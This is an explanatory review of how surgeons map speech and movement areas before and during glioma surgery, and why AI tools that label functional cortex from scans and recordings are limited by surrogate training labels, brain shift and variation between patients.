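# Why brain plasticity and anatomical variation limit AI tools that locate functional areas in brain surgery

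## Functional areas of the cortex and how surgeons find them

Functional brain mapping identifies which patches of an individual patient's brain surface carry speech, movement and sensation, so that a surgeon can remove a tumour without destroying them. Since the early twentieth century, surgeons have done this by applying a weak electric current to the exposed brain and watching what the patient can no longer do. Scanners later allowed mapping before the operation, and software now uses scans and recordings to label patches as functional or safe. How far a surgeon can trust these labels depends first on what the older methods measure, because researchers use their results to train and test the software.

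### Gliomas and the price of removing them

Most of these tumours are gliomas, which arise from the brain's supporting cells. They have no clean edge because their cells spread among working neurons, so the surgeon has to decide where to stop. Low-grade gliomas grow over years, and glioblastomas over weeks to months. Pathologists also classify gliomas by whether a gene called IDH is mutated. IDH-mutant tumours usually grow more slowly than those without the mutation, called IDH-wildtype, which include glioblastoma. In *A Permanent but Not Transient Postoperative Deficit Has Impact on OS* (OS is overall survival), Klingenschmid, Demetz and colleagues (2026) studied 496 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck and found a mean survival of 94 months with an IDH-mutant tumour and 20 months with an IDH-wildtype one.

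Glioblastoma patients live longer when surgeons remove more of the tumour. *Extent of resection and its association with overall survival* (Geens, Rizani and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies of 26,167 patients. Median survival was 12.2 months after a biopsy alone, 12.5 months after partial removal, and 17.5 months after removal of essentially all the tissue that lights up with contrast dye on MRI. It was 28.2 months when surgeons removed tissue beyond that area, but only 284 patients were in this group. Geens and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Patients were not randomly assigned to larger operations, and tumours far from the speech and movement areas are easier to remove whole, so some of the survival gap probably comes from differences between patients rather than from the surgery.

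Cutting too far can also harm patients by causing new deficits. In the Innsbruck series, IDH-wildtype patients who had a new deficit three to six months after surgery survived 14 months, against 29 months for those without one. Deficits that cleared up before that visit made no measurable difference to survival. Klingenschmid and colleagues note that tumour regrowth can also cause a new deficit, so surgery may not account for the whole gap. *Neurosurgical Clinical Trials for Glioblastoma* describes an older series of 306 glioblastoma patients in which the gap was smaller. Patients without a new deficit survived 12.8 months, compared with 9.6 for those with a language deficit and 9.0 for those with a motor deficit. Lasting deficits did not shorten survival in IDH-mutant patients, but these patients may live with the deficit for eight years.

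A mapping tool can therefore fail a patient by missing a functional site or by flagging a harmless one, and these errors are not equally serious. Chen, Bergsneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative functional brain mapping for glioma surgery*, cite an international glioblastoma study in which patients with complete removal and no deficit did best, with a median survival of 19 months. Patients with incomplete removal and no deficit lived about as long as patients with complete removal and a deficit, but the second group spent that time unable to speak or move normally. A surgeon can check a needless warning by stimulating the spot, and tumour left behind can still be treated with radiotherapy, drugs or a second operation, but removed cortex does not grow back. A needless warning still does harm if the surgeon follows it without checking, because it turns a complete removal into a partial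 one.

### Eloquent cortex and the tracts beneath it

Surgeons call cortex eloquent when removing it would cause a lasting deficit, usually in speech, movement or sensation. The clearest example is the primary motor cortex, a fold just in front of the central sulcus, the groove between the frontal and parietal lobes. It controls the opposite side of the body in a rough order, with the face low on the side of the brain, the hand above it and the leg over the top. Even this area lacks sharp borders. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* (Alexandratou, Sefcikova and colleagues, 2025) compiled 4,325 positive sites from 954 patients, where stimulation had disrupted or otherwise changed the function being tested. The 816 sites for movement centred on the motor fold in both hemispheres but extended into the fold behind it and the frontal folds ahead.

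The two classical language areas are Broca's area, at the back of the lower frontal lobe, and Wernicke's area, towards the back of the upper temporal lobe. Both are in the hemisphere that is dominant for language, which in most people is the left. They were identified by studying nineteenth-century patients with brain damage, and their names are less exact than they sound. When researchers later scanned Broca's specimens with MRI, they found that the damage was larger and reached deeper than he had described.

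The supplementary motor area, on the upper and inner part of the frontal lobe, helps to start and order movements and speech. It fits the definition of eloquent cortex poorly, because patients who lose it often wake up weak on one side or unable to speak but mostly recover, often within a month. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose protocol Chen and colleagues describe, surgeons remove tumours in this area with the patient asleep, because in their experience awake testing makes them stop too early and does not prevent the temporary deficit.

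Bundles of nerve fibres, called tracts, connect these areas and are just as important. The corticospinal tract carries commands from the motor cortex to the spinal cord. The arcuate fasciculus links the frontal and temporal language regions, and disturbing it tends to make patients garble the sounds of words. The inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, which runs lower, has more to do with meaning, so disturbing it might make a patient say "fork" for "spoon". Even a perfect map of the brain's surface would not reduce the risk of damaging these tracts, and Chen and colleagues report that most lasting deficits arise while the surgeon works in this white matter, below the cortex.

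Surgeons do not agree on which brain structures count as "eloquent". Rammeloo, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Preoperative assessment of tumor eloquence and resectability*, asked 157 neurosurgeons in 25 countries to rate structures from 1 (not eloquent) to 5 (very eloquent). The primary motor cortex averaged 4.8 and the cortical language areas 4.7. Several tracts scored little above 3, and their ratings varied widely. At least three quarters of respondents agreed that the tumour lay in or near eloquent tissue in seven of twelve patient cases, and they agreed on the whole surgical plan in only one. Only about 2% of the surgeons who received the survey answered it, so the exact levels of agreement are uncertain. The disagreement still matters for software, because there is no settled standard for labelling structures outside the core motor and language areas.

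### An awake operation, step by step

In direct electrical stimulation (DES), surgeons apply a brief current to the exposed brain to see whether it disrupts a function. The neurosurgeon Otfrid Foerster pioneered the technique, and Wilder Penfield developed it further in Montreal. *Involvement of White Matter Language Tracts in Glioma* still calls it the clinical gold standard for mapping movement, sensation and language. Details vary between hospitals; the steps below follow the UCSF protocol for language mapping.

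Before the day of surgery, an examiner asks the patient to name pictures, read words and make sentences. The examiner removes any item the patient cannot reliably get right, so that a mistake during surgery can be attributed to the electrical current. A patient who misnames more than 35% of the pictures first receives drugs to reduce brain swelling. If that does not help, surgeons usually do not attempt formal language mapping.

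The anaesthetist sedates the patient, and local anaesthetic numbs the scalp, before the surgeon removes a window of skull over the tumour. The brain has no pain receptors, so the patient can be awake for testing. The anaesthetist stops the sedatives at least 15 minutes beforehand. The surgical team keeps ice-cold saline ready to pour on the cortex in case the electrical current used for testing starts a seizure.

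Next the surgeon finds a working current, using a probe with two tips 5 mm apart. The surgeon starts at 2 milliamps (mA) and raises the current until it disrupts a function, reaches 4 mA, or causes an after-discharge. An after-discharge is a burst of abnormal activity that outlasts the stimulation and can grow into a seizure, so if one appears, the surgeon lowers the current by 1 mA.

The surgeon then begins mapping, at sites about 1 cm apart. While the patient names pictures, the surgeon holds the probe on one site for three or four seconds, then waits four to ten seconds before stimulating another. Each site is tested at least three times, but never twice in a row. A site counts as positive if at least two of the three tests produce an error: the patient stops speaking, cannot find the word, or says the wrong word or sound. Silence does not count as a language error if it happens only because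 the current has made the muscles of the face or tongue contract. A neuropsychologist judges the answers, and the surgeon lays a numbered tag on each positive site. To map movement, the team watches for a twitch of the hand or face, or detects it with electrodes on the muscles. UCSF now does most of its motor mapping with the patient asleep.

The surgeon enters the brain through negative sites, where stimulation disrupted nothing, and leaves 5 to 10 mm of tissue around every positive site. In the white matter, the surgeon alternates between cutting and stimulating. Near the corticospinal tract, the UCSF team switches to a single-tipped probe, for which each milliamp needed to produce a twitch corresponds to roughly one millimetre of distance from the tract. A response at 5 mA means the tract is about 5 mm away, and the surgeon starts to hold back. Because UCSF opens the skull only as far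 as the tumour's borders, the surgeon sometimes finds no positive site and proceeds on negative findings alone.

*Awake Craniotomy Versus General Anesthesia for Resection of High-Grade Gliomas* (Nowacka, Śniegocki and colleagues, 2026) compares awake mapping with surgery under general anaesthesia. Across two studies with 1,111 patients, 13% of awake patients had a neurological deficit three months after the operation, against 21% of the others. Awake patients also survived longer, at 18.5 months against 14.4, but the only randomised trial, which was small, favoured general anaesthesia on survival. The evidence on deficits is stronger, but surgeons select patients who are fit enough to be woken, which makes the method look better than it is.

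### What the other methods measure

Task fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow to active neurons brings more oxygen than they use, and oxygen-rich blood gives a slightly stronger MRI signal. In the scanner, the patient alternates between rest and a task, such as tapping the fingers or silently thinking of verbs. Software then checks each small cube of brain for a signal that rises and falls with the task, and colours the cubes that pass a statistical threshold. *Resting-State vs. Task-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Neurosurgical Planning* (Rakowski, Koc and colleagues, 2026) explains that a looser threshold gives a bigger patch and that a different language task can give a different map. The method also relies on blood flow following nerve activity, but a tumour can break this link (neurovascular uncoupling). About 70% of the surgeons surveyed by Rammeloo and colleagues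 use fMRI to plan operations.

Resting-state fMRI uses the same blood-oxygen signal without a task. While a person lies still, the signal rises and falls slowly, taking ten seconds or more per cycle, and regions that belong to the same system tend to rise and fall together. An analyst can place a "seed" in the hand area and map every region whose signal correlates with it, or let an algorithm split the recording into independent networks and then pick out the one that looks like language. Six to twelve minutes of scanning yield several networks at once, and the patient can be a small child, sedated or unable to speak. The resulting map shows only which regions fluctuate together, so the language network has to be inferred from its shape and position.

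Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical activity from a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain, so it too requires an open skull. The main signal of interest is high-gamma activity, at roughly 70 to 150 cycles per second, which rises when the cortex under an electrode is active. ECoG tracks events within milliseconds, while fMRI lags by seconds. *Intraoperative Techniques for Language Mapping in Brain Surgery* (Silva de Camargo, de Oliveira Santos e Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which Broca's area showed no activation as patients began to speak. The researchers concluded that the area prepares and routes information for speech but does not drive articulation. Recording alone does not provoke seizures, but it covers only the cortex under the sheet and none of the tracts below.

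Navigated TMS is the only one of the four methods that stimulates the cortex. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces a current in the cortex beneath, and a camera system matches the coil's position to the patient's MRI. To map movement, the examiner looks for a muscle response. *Preoperative mapping techniques for brain tumor surgery* (Leone, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting motor maps lie on average 2 to 4 mm from those of DES. To map language, the examiner uses short trains of pulses to interrupt picture naming, much as the probe does in surgery. The language maps are far less reliable. Across studies, between 13% and 98% of DES-negative sites were also negative with navigated TMS.

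### Participation and necessity

fMRI and ECoG show which areas take part in a task. The surgeon needs to know which areas the task cannot do without. Someone naming a picture also looks at it, pays attention, holds back wrong answers and hears their own voice, and all of that activates cortex. Some of this cortex the patient could lose and still name pictures. According to Leone and colleagues, there is no established way to tell the two kinds of activation apart on a task fMRI map.

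In one series in their review, task fMRI of Wernicke's area showed activity at 93% of the sites where DES was positive, but it correctly ruled out only 18% of the sites where DES was negative. Areas that take part in a task without being essential to it may not explain all the extra activity, since blurred images and a lenient threshold would also enlarge the map. Still, a surgeon who spared all the tissue that fMRI showed as active in that region would have left much removable tissue in place.

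DES interferes with the cortex, so it can test whether a function depends on a particular patch. Recordings of ordinary activity can't test this, however detailed they are. *Direct electrical stimulation mapping of cognitive functions in the human brain* (Mahon, Miozzo and Pilcher, 2019) describes the effect of DES as a transient "lesion". The patient has to manage without the patch for a few seconds, and if naming fails during that time, naming needed the patch. Navigated TMS applies the same test through the skull, but with a less precise target.

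Tissue that is necessary during those few seconds of stimulation may not be necessary permanently. Penfield divided the cortex that responds to stimulation into indispensable tissue, whose loss leaves a permanent and significant deficit, and dispensable tissue, whose loss patients mostly recover from. *Language Mapping Using Stereo Electroencephalography* describes the match between stimulation and lasting deficits as well established for the primary motor cortex but an open question for language. DES also produces errors, but it remains the reference because no other method comes as close to showing whether removing tissue would cause a lasting deficit. A model that learns only from activation maps is trained to predict which areas are active during a task, which is an easier problem.

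### Why surgeons want a substitute

Stimulation is slow. By the UCSF timings, three tests of one site take 20 to 40 seconds, so twenty sites take roughly 7 to 14 minutes for one task at one current. Testing reading, repetition or a second language means repeating the process each time, and the patient tires. Stimulation also tests only a small part of the cortex. Alexandratou and colleagues put the area that one stimulation disables at about 5 square millimetres, but on a 1 cm grid each test has to represent about 100 square millimetres. By contrast, a scan covers the whole brain, and an ECoG sheet records from all its electrodes at once.

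The current can also trigger seizures, a risk Chen and colleagues put at 3.4% to 12.6% of operations. They list seizures among the leading causes of failed mapping, although their senior surgeon has never had to abandon a case because of one. The patient has to stay awake and cooperate while the skull is open. Nowacka and colleagues note that some patients describe this as empowering, while others are left with intrusive memories. Patients who already have speech damage from the tumour may not qualify, even though they have the least function to spare.

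Awake surgery also requires an anaesthetist used to waking patients mid-operation, someone trained to judge language errors, and a practised surgeon. Four in five of the surgeons who answered a survey by Rammeloo and colleagues had done fewer than 100 awake operations in their career. At Innsbruck, 45% of the gliomas involved eloquent areas, but surgeons used stimulation in only 27% of operations. Poorer health systems face harder limits. *Awake Craniotomy in Africa* lists missing sedatives, missing monitoring equipment and a shortage of experienced surgeons and anaesthetists.

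Software could ease some of these shortages, depending on what input it needs. One Moroccan centre in the African review lacked functional MRI, tract imaging and surgical navigation, so a program that reads fMRI would be no use there. A program that reads ECoG still requires an open skull, electrodes and, for speech tasks, an awake patient. Most hospitals are likely to have ordinary structural MRI, since 96% of the surgeons in the survey already use it to judge where eloquent areas lie.

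## How automated tools turn scans and recordings into functional labels

A structural MRI shows the brain's folds but not their functions, so software needs another source for that information. The simplest is an atlas, a labelled map compiled from many healthy brains. Software stretches the atlas to fit the patient's scan, then gives each patch of cortex the label of the atlas area that overlaps it. A tumour pushes tissue aside and makes the fit less accurate. Doyen, Nicholas and colleagues warn in *Connectivity-based parcellation of normal and anatomically distorted human cerebral cortex* that poor alignment, distortion and differences in resolution can misplace labels by several millimetres. Newer tools therefore also measure the patient's own brain connections or activity.

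### Naming areas by their connections

Quicktome, a planning program from the Australian company Omniscient Neurotechnology, starts with an atlas and then corrects it. Doyen and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company, described the method in a 2021 paper that the Quicktome brochure cites. The method needs a structural scan and a diffusion scan. Diffusion MRI measures the direction in which water moves most freely, and water moves more easily along a nerve fibre than across it. Software follows these directions through the white matter and draws the likely fibre routes, known as streamlines. Lin, Dadario and colleagues ran Omniscient's software on scans of 80 healthy people for *Discernible interindividual patterns of global efficiency decline during theoretical brain surgery* (2024) and obtained about 300,000 streamlines per brain.

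The atlas has 180 areas in each half of the cortex and 19 deeper structures, 379 in all. The software warps the atlas onto the brain, which gives every voxel (a small cube of tissue) a provisional label. It then counts the streamlines that run from each voxel to each area. These 379 counts are a kind of connection fingerprint for the voxel. A voxel in Broca's area, for example, might have many streamlines to the temporal language regions and almost none to the visual cortex.

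Doyen and colleagues trained a classifier on the fingerprints of 178 healthy people, and the version Lin and colleagues describe used 200. The classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' mistakes, and returns the area that best matches a fingerprint. For a new patient, the software repeats the warp and the count. The classifier then reassigns voxels whose connections fit a different area better than the one the warp assigned. The surgeon receives a map of named areas on the patient's own brain scan.

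In 40 glioma patients, the classifier reassigned an average of 5.5% of cortical voxels, compared with 2.65% in healthy people. The rate should be higher in distorted brains, but a higher rate doesn't mean the new labels are right. Doyen and colleagues checked that the map left surgical cavities and dead tumour unlabelled, that areas had moved in the direction the tumour was pushing, that they lay on the correct side of major grooves, and that known tracts supported them. A map could pass all four checks and still put a language area's name on cortex that the patient does not need for speech. The paper's senior author, Michael Sughrue of Omniscient, had operated on all 40 patients and also assessed the maps, so the assessment was not independent.

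The training labels came from the warped atlas, so the classifier learned to reproduce atlas areas from connections, without any information about what each patch does. It can assign an area only to voxels near that area's usual position, which prevents absurd labels but also means that the map cannot show an area that lies far from there. Voxels where no streamline ends, including those in the lesion, get no label from the classifier. Since gliomas infiltrate working tissue, the method may give no information about some of the tissue the surgeon most wants to know about.

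Quicktome can label a patch of the brain as area 44, which is part of Broca's area. Even if the label is correct, the surgeon still has to infer whether this patient needs that patch to speak, based on what area 44 does in other people.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first cleared Quicktome for diffusion scans on 9 March 2021, according to Innolitics, a company that republishes the agency's device files. A second clearance in May 2023 added resting-state fMRI maps from seeds in the motor, language and visual systems. To get this type of clearance, a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2023 Omniscient compared Quicktome with StealthViz, a Medtronic program that processes task fMRI.

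Innolitics lists no clinical trial for the 2023 clearance. Omniscient showed that the regions active in task fMRI fell within Quicktome's resting-state maps across a range of seeds and thresholds. Clinicians also rated the two kinds of map as comparable for planning surgery. The first result is limited evidence of accuracy, because a large enough map will contain almost any task activation. It also gives little idea of how much cortex Quicktome marks that surgeons could safely remove.

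### Neural networks for resting-state scans

A seed-based map depends on where the analyst puts the seed. Researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by training neural networks to identify the language or motor system automatically. Two early designs, both from 2020, differ mainly in whose brain data the researchers used for training.

Luckett, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping of the Language Network With Deep Learning*, used resting-state scans from 2,795 people without brain tumours, with about 14 minutes of data per person. They started from 169 regions that earlier research had sorted into 11 brain networks, including one for language, and trained a 49-layer convolutional network to assign parts of the brain to these 11 groups. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, here cubes three or five voxels wide, and combines the results layer by layer into larger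 patterns. For a new scan, the trained model maps the probability that each voxel belongs to the language network.

Luckett and colleagues tested the network on 35 patients with brain tumours and judged its output against a map pooled from 107 published fMRI studies of language comprehension. The network's map, averaged across the patients, clearly showed both Broca's and Wernicke's areas. Task fMRI in the same patients, who silently thought of words beginning with a given letter, also showed activity in attention and control regions that are not specific to language. The network still produced a usable map from under four minutes of scanning, although nearly twelve were available.

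This test assessed results for the average patient, but a surgeon needs to know where functional areas lie in a particular patient. If one person's language area lay two centimetres from the usual spot, the mean over 35 people would barely change, and a correct map of that person's brain would count as partly wrong when compared with the pooled map. Luckett and colleagues also did not correct for tissue that the tumours had displaced.

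In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework to Localize the Eloquent Cortex*, Nandakumar, D'souza and colleagues (2020) trained their network on tumour patients, arguing that an earlier network trained on healthy people might not cope with the changes a tumour causes. Their data came from 56 patients who had both resting-state and task fMRI before surgery.

They divided each brain into 384 regions and cut the resting-state scan into overlapping 90-second windows. For each window, they computed a 384 × 384 table of how similar each pair of regions' signals were, using the formula W = exp(XᵀX/ε − 1). X holds the signals of all the regions during the window, and ε controls how fast the values fall as similarity drops. One branch of the model applies filters along the rows and columns of these tables to find patterns in each region's connections. Another branch weights some windows more heavily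 than others, because the language and motor systems go in and out of synchrony during a scan.

The model then labels every region as eloquent, tumour or background, separately for language and for movements of the fingers, feet and tongue. These four outputs share most of the model, so a patient who did only some of the tasks in the scanner still contributes to training. This helped because all 56 patients did a language task but only 17 did the foot task.

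Nandakumar and colleagues had no stimulation results to train on, so they used task fMRI as a surrogate label. They counted a region as eloquent if task fMRI showed activity in most of its voxels. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random eloquent region above a random region of another kind; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On data left out of training, the AUC was 0.80 for language and between 0.82 and 0.84 for the three movements. These figures measure agreement with task fMRI, so even a model with a perfect score would reproduce all of its false positives.

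Gliomas can contain working cortex, but Nandakumar and colleagues' model cannot flag it, because a region labelled as tumour can't also be labelled as eloquent. They also set the tumour's rows and columns in each table to zero, on the grounds that tumours do not function.

In June 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Cirrus, a resting-state program of this general kind from Sora Neuroscience, for sale in the United States as equivalent to the resting-state part of Quicktome. Sora cites supporting studies by several of Luckett's co-authors, although the clearance does not identify the algorithm as theirs. Cirrus aligns the fMRI with a structural scan, measures how strongly signals from different places correlate, and scores each place for membership in the sensorimotor, language and vision networks. The algorithm is fixed, so it doesn't learn from new patients.

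Sora developed the Cirrus algorithm with training scans from 48 adults without neurological impairment and tested it on 692 more. It then ran Cirrus on existing scans of tumour and epilepsy patients aged 3 to 71. The sensorimotor and language maps had spatial correlations of 0.83 and 0.79 with maps from earlier studies. Some of those studies had compared their maps with DES, so this part of the evidence involves DES only indirectly. For vision, Sora compared Cirrus with task fMRI in 26 patients and found an AUC of 0.84.

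The clearance warns that Cirrus maps of healthy people varied between repeat scans, although nobody expected their functional areas to have changed. Some of what a single map shows must therefore be noise. The same passage describes programs of this type as "not intended to replace direct functional mapping procedures".

### Classifiers for electrical recordings

Electrocorticography (ECoG) classifiers work during the operation. Software reduces the recording from each electrode to a few numbers, such as the strength of high-gamma activity or how much it changes when the patient speaks. The classifier then turns these numbers into a probability that the cortex under that electrode is functional.

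The surgeon can stimulate the same sites minutes later, so researchers can train these classifiers on DES results instead of surrogate labels. But suitable patients are scarce, because each must have open-skull surgery that includes both a recording and a stimulation map. Even with these labels, the classifier has to infer from activity whether a function depends on the tissue.

### Labelling what a camera can see

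In August 2026, University College London Hospitals announced an operation that *World-first* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) described as brain surgery guided live by AI. The patient, 48-year-old Rhys Hibbert, had a tumour on his pituitary gland, which lies just beneath the optic nerves and close to major blood vessels. The tumour measured 11 mm and the operation took place in May, according to *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* (Stanciuc, 2026). The surgeons reached the tumour with an endoscope passed through the nose. As they worked, software analysed the endoscope's video and highlighted nerves, blood vessels and instruments. The surgeons removed the tumour and Hibbert's sight improved, but a single case without a comparison can't show how much the software contributed.

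"Guided" may also be too strong a word. According to Syfrah, a website that carries the trial's registration, the trial puts the software's output on tablets for trainees and nurses, not in front of the lead surgeon. *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery* describes an early trial of the same kind of system in six pituitary patients, with the output on a secondary monitor. The system ran in four of the operations and failed before surgery in the other two because of a reboot fault. The researchers found no complications from its use.

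A system of this kind labels structures that are visible in the picture. Experienced surgeons can create a training set by outlining the optic nerve in many video frames. During the operation, the surgeon can compare the label on the screen with the nerve itself. Labeling is still difficult, and Sarwin and colleagues, who work on similar software, list deforming tissue, unclear boundaries, bleeding and reflected light among the obstacles. But once the software has found the optic nerve, there is little doubt about what the nerve does, since it carries vision in everyone.

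Software can learn to recognise a gyrus (a fold of the cortex) in a scan or photograph. But two patches on the same gyrus can look identical, even though stimulating one may stop the patient speaking and stimulating the other does nothing. No expert could outline the parts a particular patient needs for speech from a photograph, so nobody can build the kind of training set that the video system relies on. Nor can anyone tell whether a label is right until someone stimulates the spot or cuts it out. Success in finding nerves on video is therefore weak evidence that software can find language areas.

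### What a functional label assumes

Tools that infer function predict whether stimulating a site would disrupt the function under test. Let y be 1 if it would and 0 if it would not, and let x be what the tool measures at that site, such as its position, connections or signal. Ideally, the tool estimates p(y = 1 | x), the probability of disruption given those measurements. It learns this relation from one group of people and applies it to a new patient, so it assumes that the same x implies the same probability in both.

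Nandakumar and colleagues explicitly assume that although the boundaries of eloquent cortex may shift between individuals, its functional connections with the rest of the brain are preserved. Doyen and colleagues make a similar assumption about physical wiring. Both assumptions are more plausible than assuming that a function sits at the same coordinates in everyone, but they are still assumptions about y, and neither team trained on y.

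When researchers train on a surrogate label z, such as activity on task fMRI, the tool estimates p(z | x) instead. Getting from there to y takes another step:

p(y = 1 | x) = Σ p(y = 1 | z, x) · p(z | x), summed over the possible values of z.

Suppose a tool gives a 90% chance that a site would be active on task fMRI, and that stimulation disrupts speech at 40% of such active sites and 5% of inactive ones. The chance that stimulation disrupts speech at this site is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 37%. A surgeon who read the 90% as that chance would overestimate it more than twofold. These numbers are invented, but predicted activation always has to be converted into a chance of disruption, and the tools described above leave that conversion to the user.

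Training on stimulation results would remove this step, but the estimate could still fail because the measurements, x, do not determine the stimulation result, y. Suppose 100 sites have identical measurements and 30 of them are positive. The best estimate for each site is a 0.3 probability of being positive. Treating all the sites as safe to remove would put 30 functional sites at risk, while sparing them all would leave 70 harmless ones in place. For sites with the same x, the lowest error rate any tool can reach is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the proportion of positive sites. Here that rate is 30%, and only a more informative measurement can lower it, because more training patients would not reveal a difference in x between the two groups.

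The estimate can also fail because **the new patient's x is unlike the training data**. The tool still returns a label, but it is extrapolating. Doyen and colleagues trained their classifier on healthy people scanned at other centres, at a magnetic field strength of 3 tesla and with 34 or 60 diffusion directions. Their glioma patients were scanned at 1.5 tesla with 24 directions, so both the brains and the scanning conditions differed from the training set. They set aside 52 healthy people from another centre to test whether the method carried over to other scanners, but those scans were also at 3 tesla and none of the brains had a tumour. Software can detect this mismatch before surgery, because it can check whether x is unusual without knowing y. Adding similar patients to the training data should reduce the mismatch.

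The hardest failure to notice is **concept shift**, a change in the relation between the measurements (x) and the functional labels (y). The measurements look ordinary but no longer mean what they meant in the training data. In a healthy brain, a patch whose blood-oxygen signal stays flat during a speech task is probably not taking part. If a tumour has broken the link between nerve activity and blood flow, a highly active patch can produce the same flat signal. A connection-based tool could make a similar error if speech had come to depend on a neighbouring patch while the long tracts still ended where they always had. The tool would then assign the wrong label based on a normal connection fingerprint.

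Checking the scans and recordings (x) alone cannot detect concept shift. Training on more healthy volunteers doesn't help either, and may increase the tool's confidence in a rule that no longer applies to the patient. Someone has to measure the site's function (y) in the patient, which during surgery means stimulating the site.

### From the map to the patient's brain

Even if every label is correct, the surgeon still needs to match the labeled scan to the patient's brain, which is done with a navigation system. Before the operation, the team typically touches points on the patient's face and scalp with a tracked pointer, and the system uses these points to line up the scan with the head. When the surgeon later points at a spot on the brain, the screen shows the matching spot on the scan and any labels there.

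The labelling tools described above export their maps before this stage. Omniscient Neurotechnology's *Communications to Health Care Providers* excludes surgical navigation and active guidance during surgery from Quicktome's functions. Quicktome exports its maps as image files for other systems, as does Cirrus. The evidence behind their clearances therefore concerns the map, not where a label ends up on the exposed brain.

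Navigation relies on the brain staying where it was in the skull during the scan. Once the surgeon opens the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, the brain moves, a movement known as brain shift. Fluid drains out and the brain sags, or swollen tissue bulges through the opening. As the surgeon removes tumour, the surrounding tissue moves into the space. Unless someone updates the system, it keeps drawing each label at its old coordinates, so a label that was correct on the scan can appear over the wrong tissue. The tool's confidence score does not reflect this error, because the tool calculated the score before the brain moved.

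Misplacing a label by 5 mm in the wrong direction would use up the smallest margin that the UCSF surgeons leave around a positive site. Errors can also add up. If a poor atlas fit misplaces a label by 3 mm and brain shift adds 4 mm in the same direction, the label is 7 mm off.

Patel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging paradigms in connectome-guided neurosurgery for central nervous system tumors*, report that overlays gradually lose accuracy during the operation as the surgeon removes tissue and the brain moves. Most lasting deficits arise in the white matter, which the surgeon reaches after the cortex. The overlay is therefore likely to be less accurate when the surgeon is deciding how close to cut to a tract than when the surgeon is choosing where to open the skull.

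Brain shift affects some methods much less than others. ECoG electrodes and the numbered tags from DES sit on the cortex and largely move with it, and live video shows the tissue's current position. Some teams use MRI or ultrasound during surgery to update the positions of labels from earlier scans, but Patel and colleagues note that this takes special infrastructure. Updating the positions also doesn't fix labels that were wrong to begin with. In one study in their review, researchers instead made a new motor map by running resting-state fMRI during the operation. Many centres more simply use the overlay to decide where to test first, then stimulate before they cut.

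## How far functional areas differ between people

A surgeon who uses a label to decide where to test first needs to know how far the function might be from that label. Awake operations give the best evidence, because each one shows where stimulation disrupted speech or movement in one person. Researchers have pooled thousands of these sites and found that language sites differ in position by centimetres between people, while movement sites are much more predictable.

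### Small patches in different places

In an influential series published in 1989, surgeons stimulated the language-dominant left hemisphere of 117 patients while the patients named objects. They counted a site as essential only if the current repeatedly caused more errors than chance could explain. In many patients the essential cortex formed compact patches of 1 to 2 square centimetres, usually one in the frontal lobe and at least one further back, in the temporal or parietal lobe. These patches usually covered much less cortex than the textbook Broca's and Wernicke's areas. Their position differed substantially between patients, and some of the differences correlated with sex and verbal intelligence. Patients aged 4 to 80 showed the same kind of pattern.

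Differences in position matter more when the patches are small. A round patch of 1.5 square centimetres is about 1.4 cm across, so if an atlas places it 1.4 cm from its true position, the label and the patch do not overlap. A surgeon who followed the atlas would spare tissue the patient could lose and might cut into tissue the patient needs.

*Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection* (Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger, 2008) reported on 250 consecutive glioma patients at UCSF, who counted, named pictures and read words during stimulation. Stimulation did not disrupt language at 3,094 of the 3,281 sites tested (94.3%). The surgeons found at least one language site in 145 patients (58%). The abstract says these patients had speech arrest, meaning they stopped speaking altogether, but the counts for each lobe include only 82 speech-arrest sites in the whole series, so the 58%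 must cover language sites of every kind.

The other 42% of patients had language areas too, but UCSF's small skull openings often did not expose them. The surgeons also found no language site in 59 of the 151 frontal lobes and 129 of the 186 temporal lobes they exposed, although textbooks associate both lobes with language. Only one patient in the frontal group and two in the temporal group had a permanent language deficit after surgery, so the mapping probably missed few essential sites. Twelve patients in each group had deficits after surgery, most of which cleared up. Swelling may explain some of these, but Sanai and colleagues could not rule out having removed language sites that the tests missed.

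### From single sites to probability maps

Sanai and colleagues also divided the cortex into one-centimetre squares and calculated how often stimulation in each square disrupted each task. The highest rate was 30.3%, for speech arrest in one square of the frontal lobe, so a surgeon stimulating there should expect the patient to keep speaking about 70% of the time. The highest rates for naming were 17.5% in the temporal lobe and 10.5% in the parietal lobe.

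Even the 30.3% is uncertain, because 10 positive results in 33 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 47%. It is also the highest rate among dozens of squares, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Chang, Breshears and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotactic probability and variability of speech arrest and anomia sites*, made finer maps from 1,768 stimulated sites in 102 patients. The highest probability on their maps was 2.5% for speech arrest, around the back of the lower frontal lobe, and 1.2% for anomia (the inability to name an object), at the back of the upper temporal lobe.

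Chang and colleagues had rescaled the maps, so these values show which places are more likely than others to test positive, not the chance that a tested spot will be positive. Across the whole series, 3.9% of sites produced speech arrest and 5.3% produced anomia, and the peak of a map of plain hit rates could hardly be lower than the average. A surgeon therefore cannot read a patient's risk from the maps.

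In 8 of the 52 patients in the same series who had speech-arrest sites, stimulation stopped speech far from the most common location, the back of the lower frontal lobe. Six had the site higher in the frontal lobe, and two had it in the temporal lobe.

*Probabilistic map of critical functional regions of the human cerebral cortex* (2014) used stimulation results from 165 patients with low-grade gliomas. Speech arrest centred on the ventral premotor cortex, at the lower end of the motor fold just behind Broca's area, not on Broca's area itself. Alexandratou and colleagues also found reliable speech-arrest clusters in the motor fold and none in Broca's area. So even in a typical patient, a correct label for Broca's area may not mark the spot where stimulation is most likely to stop speech.

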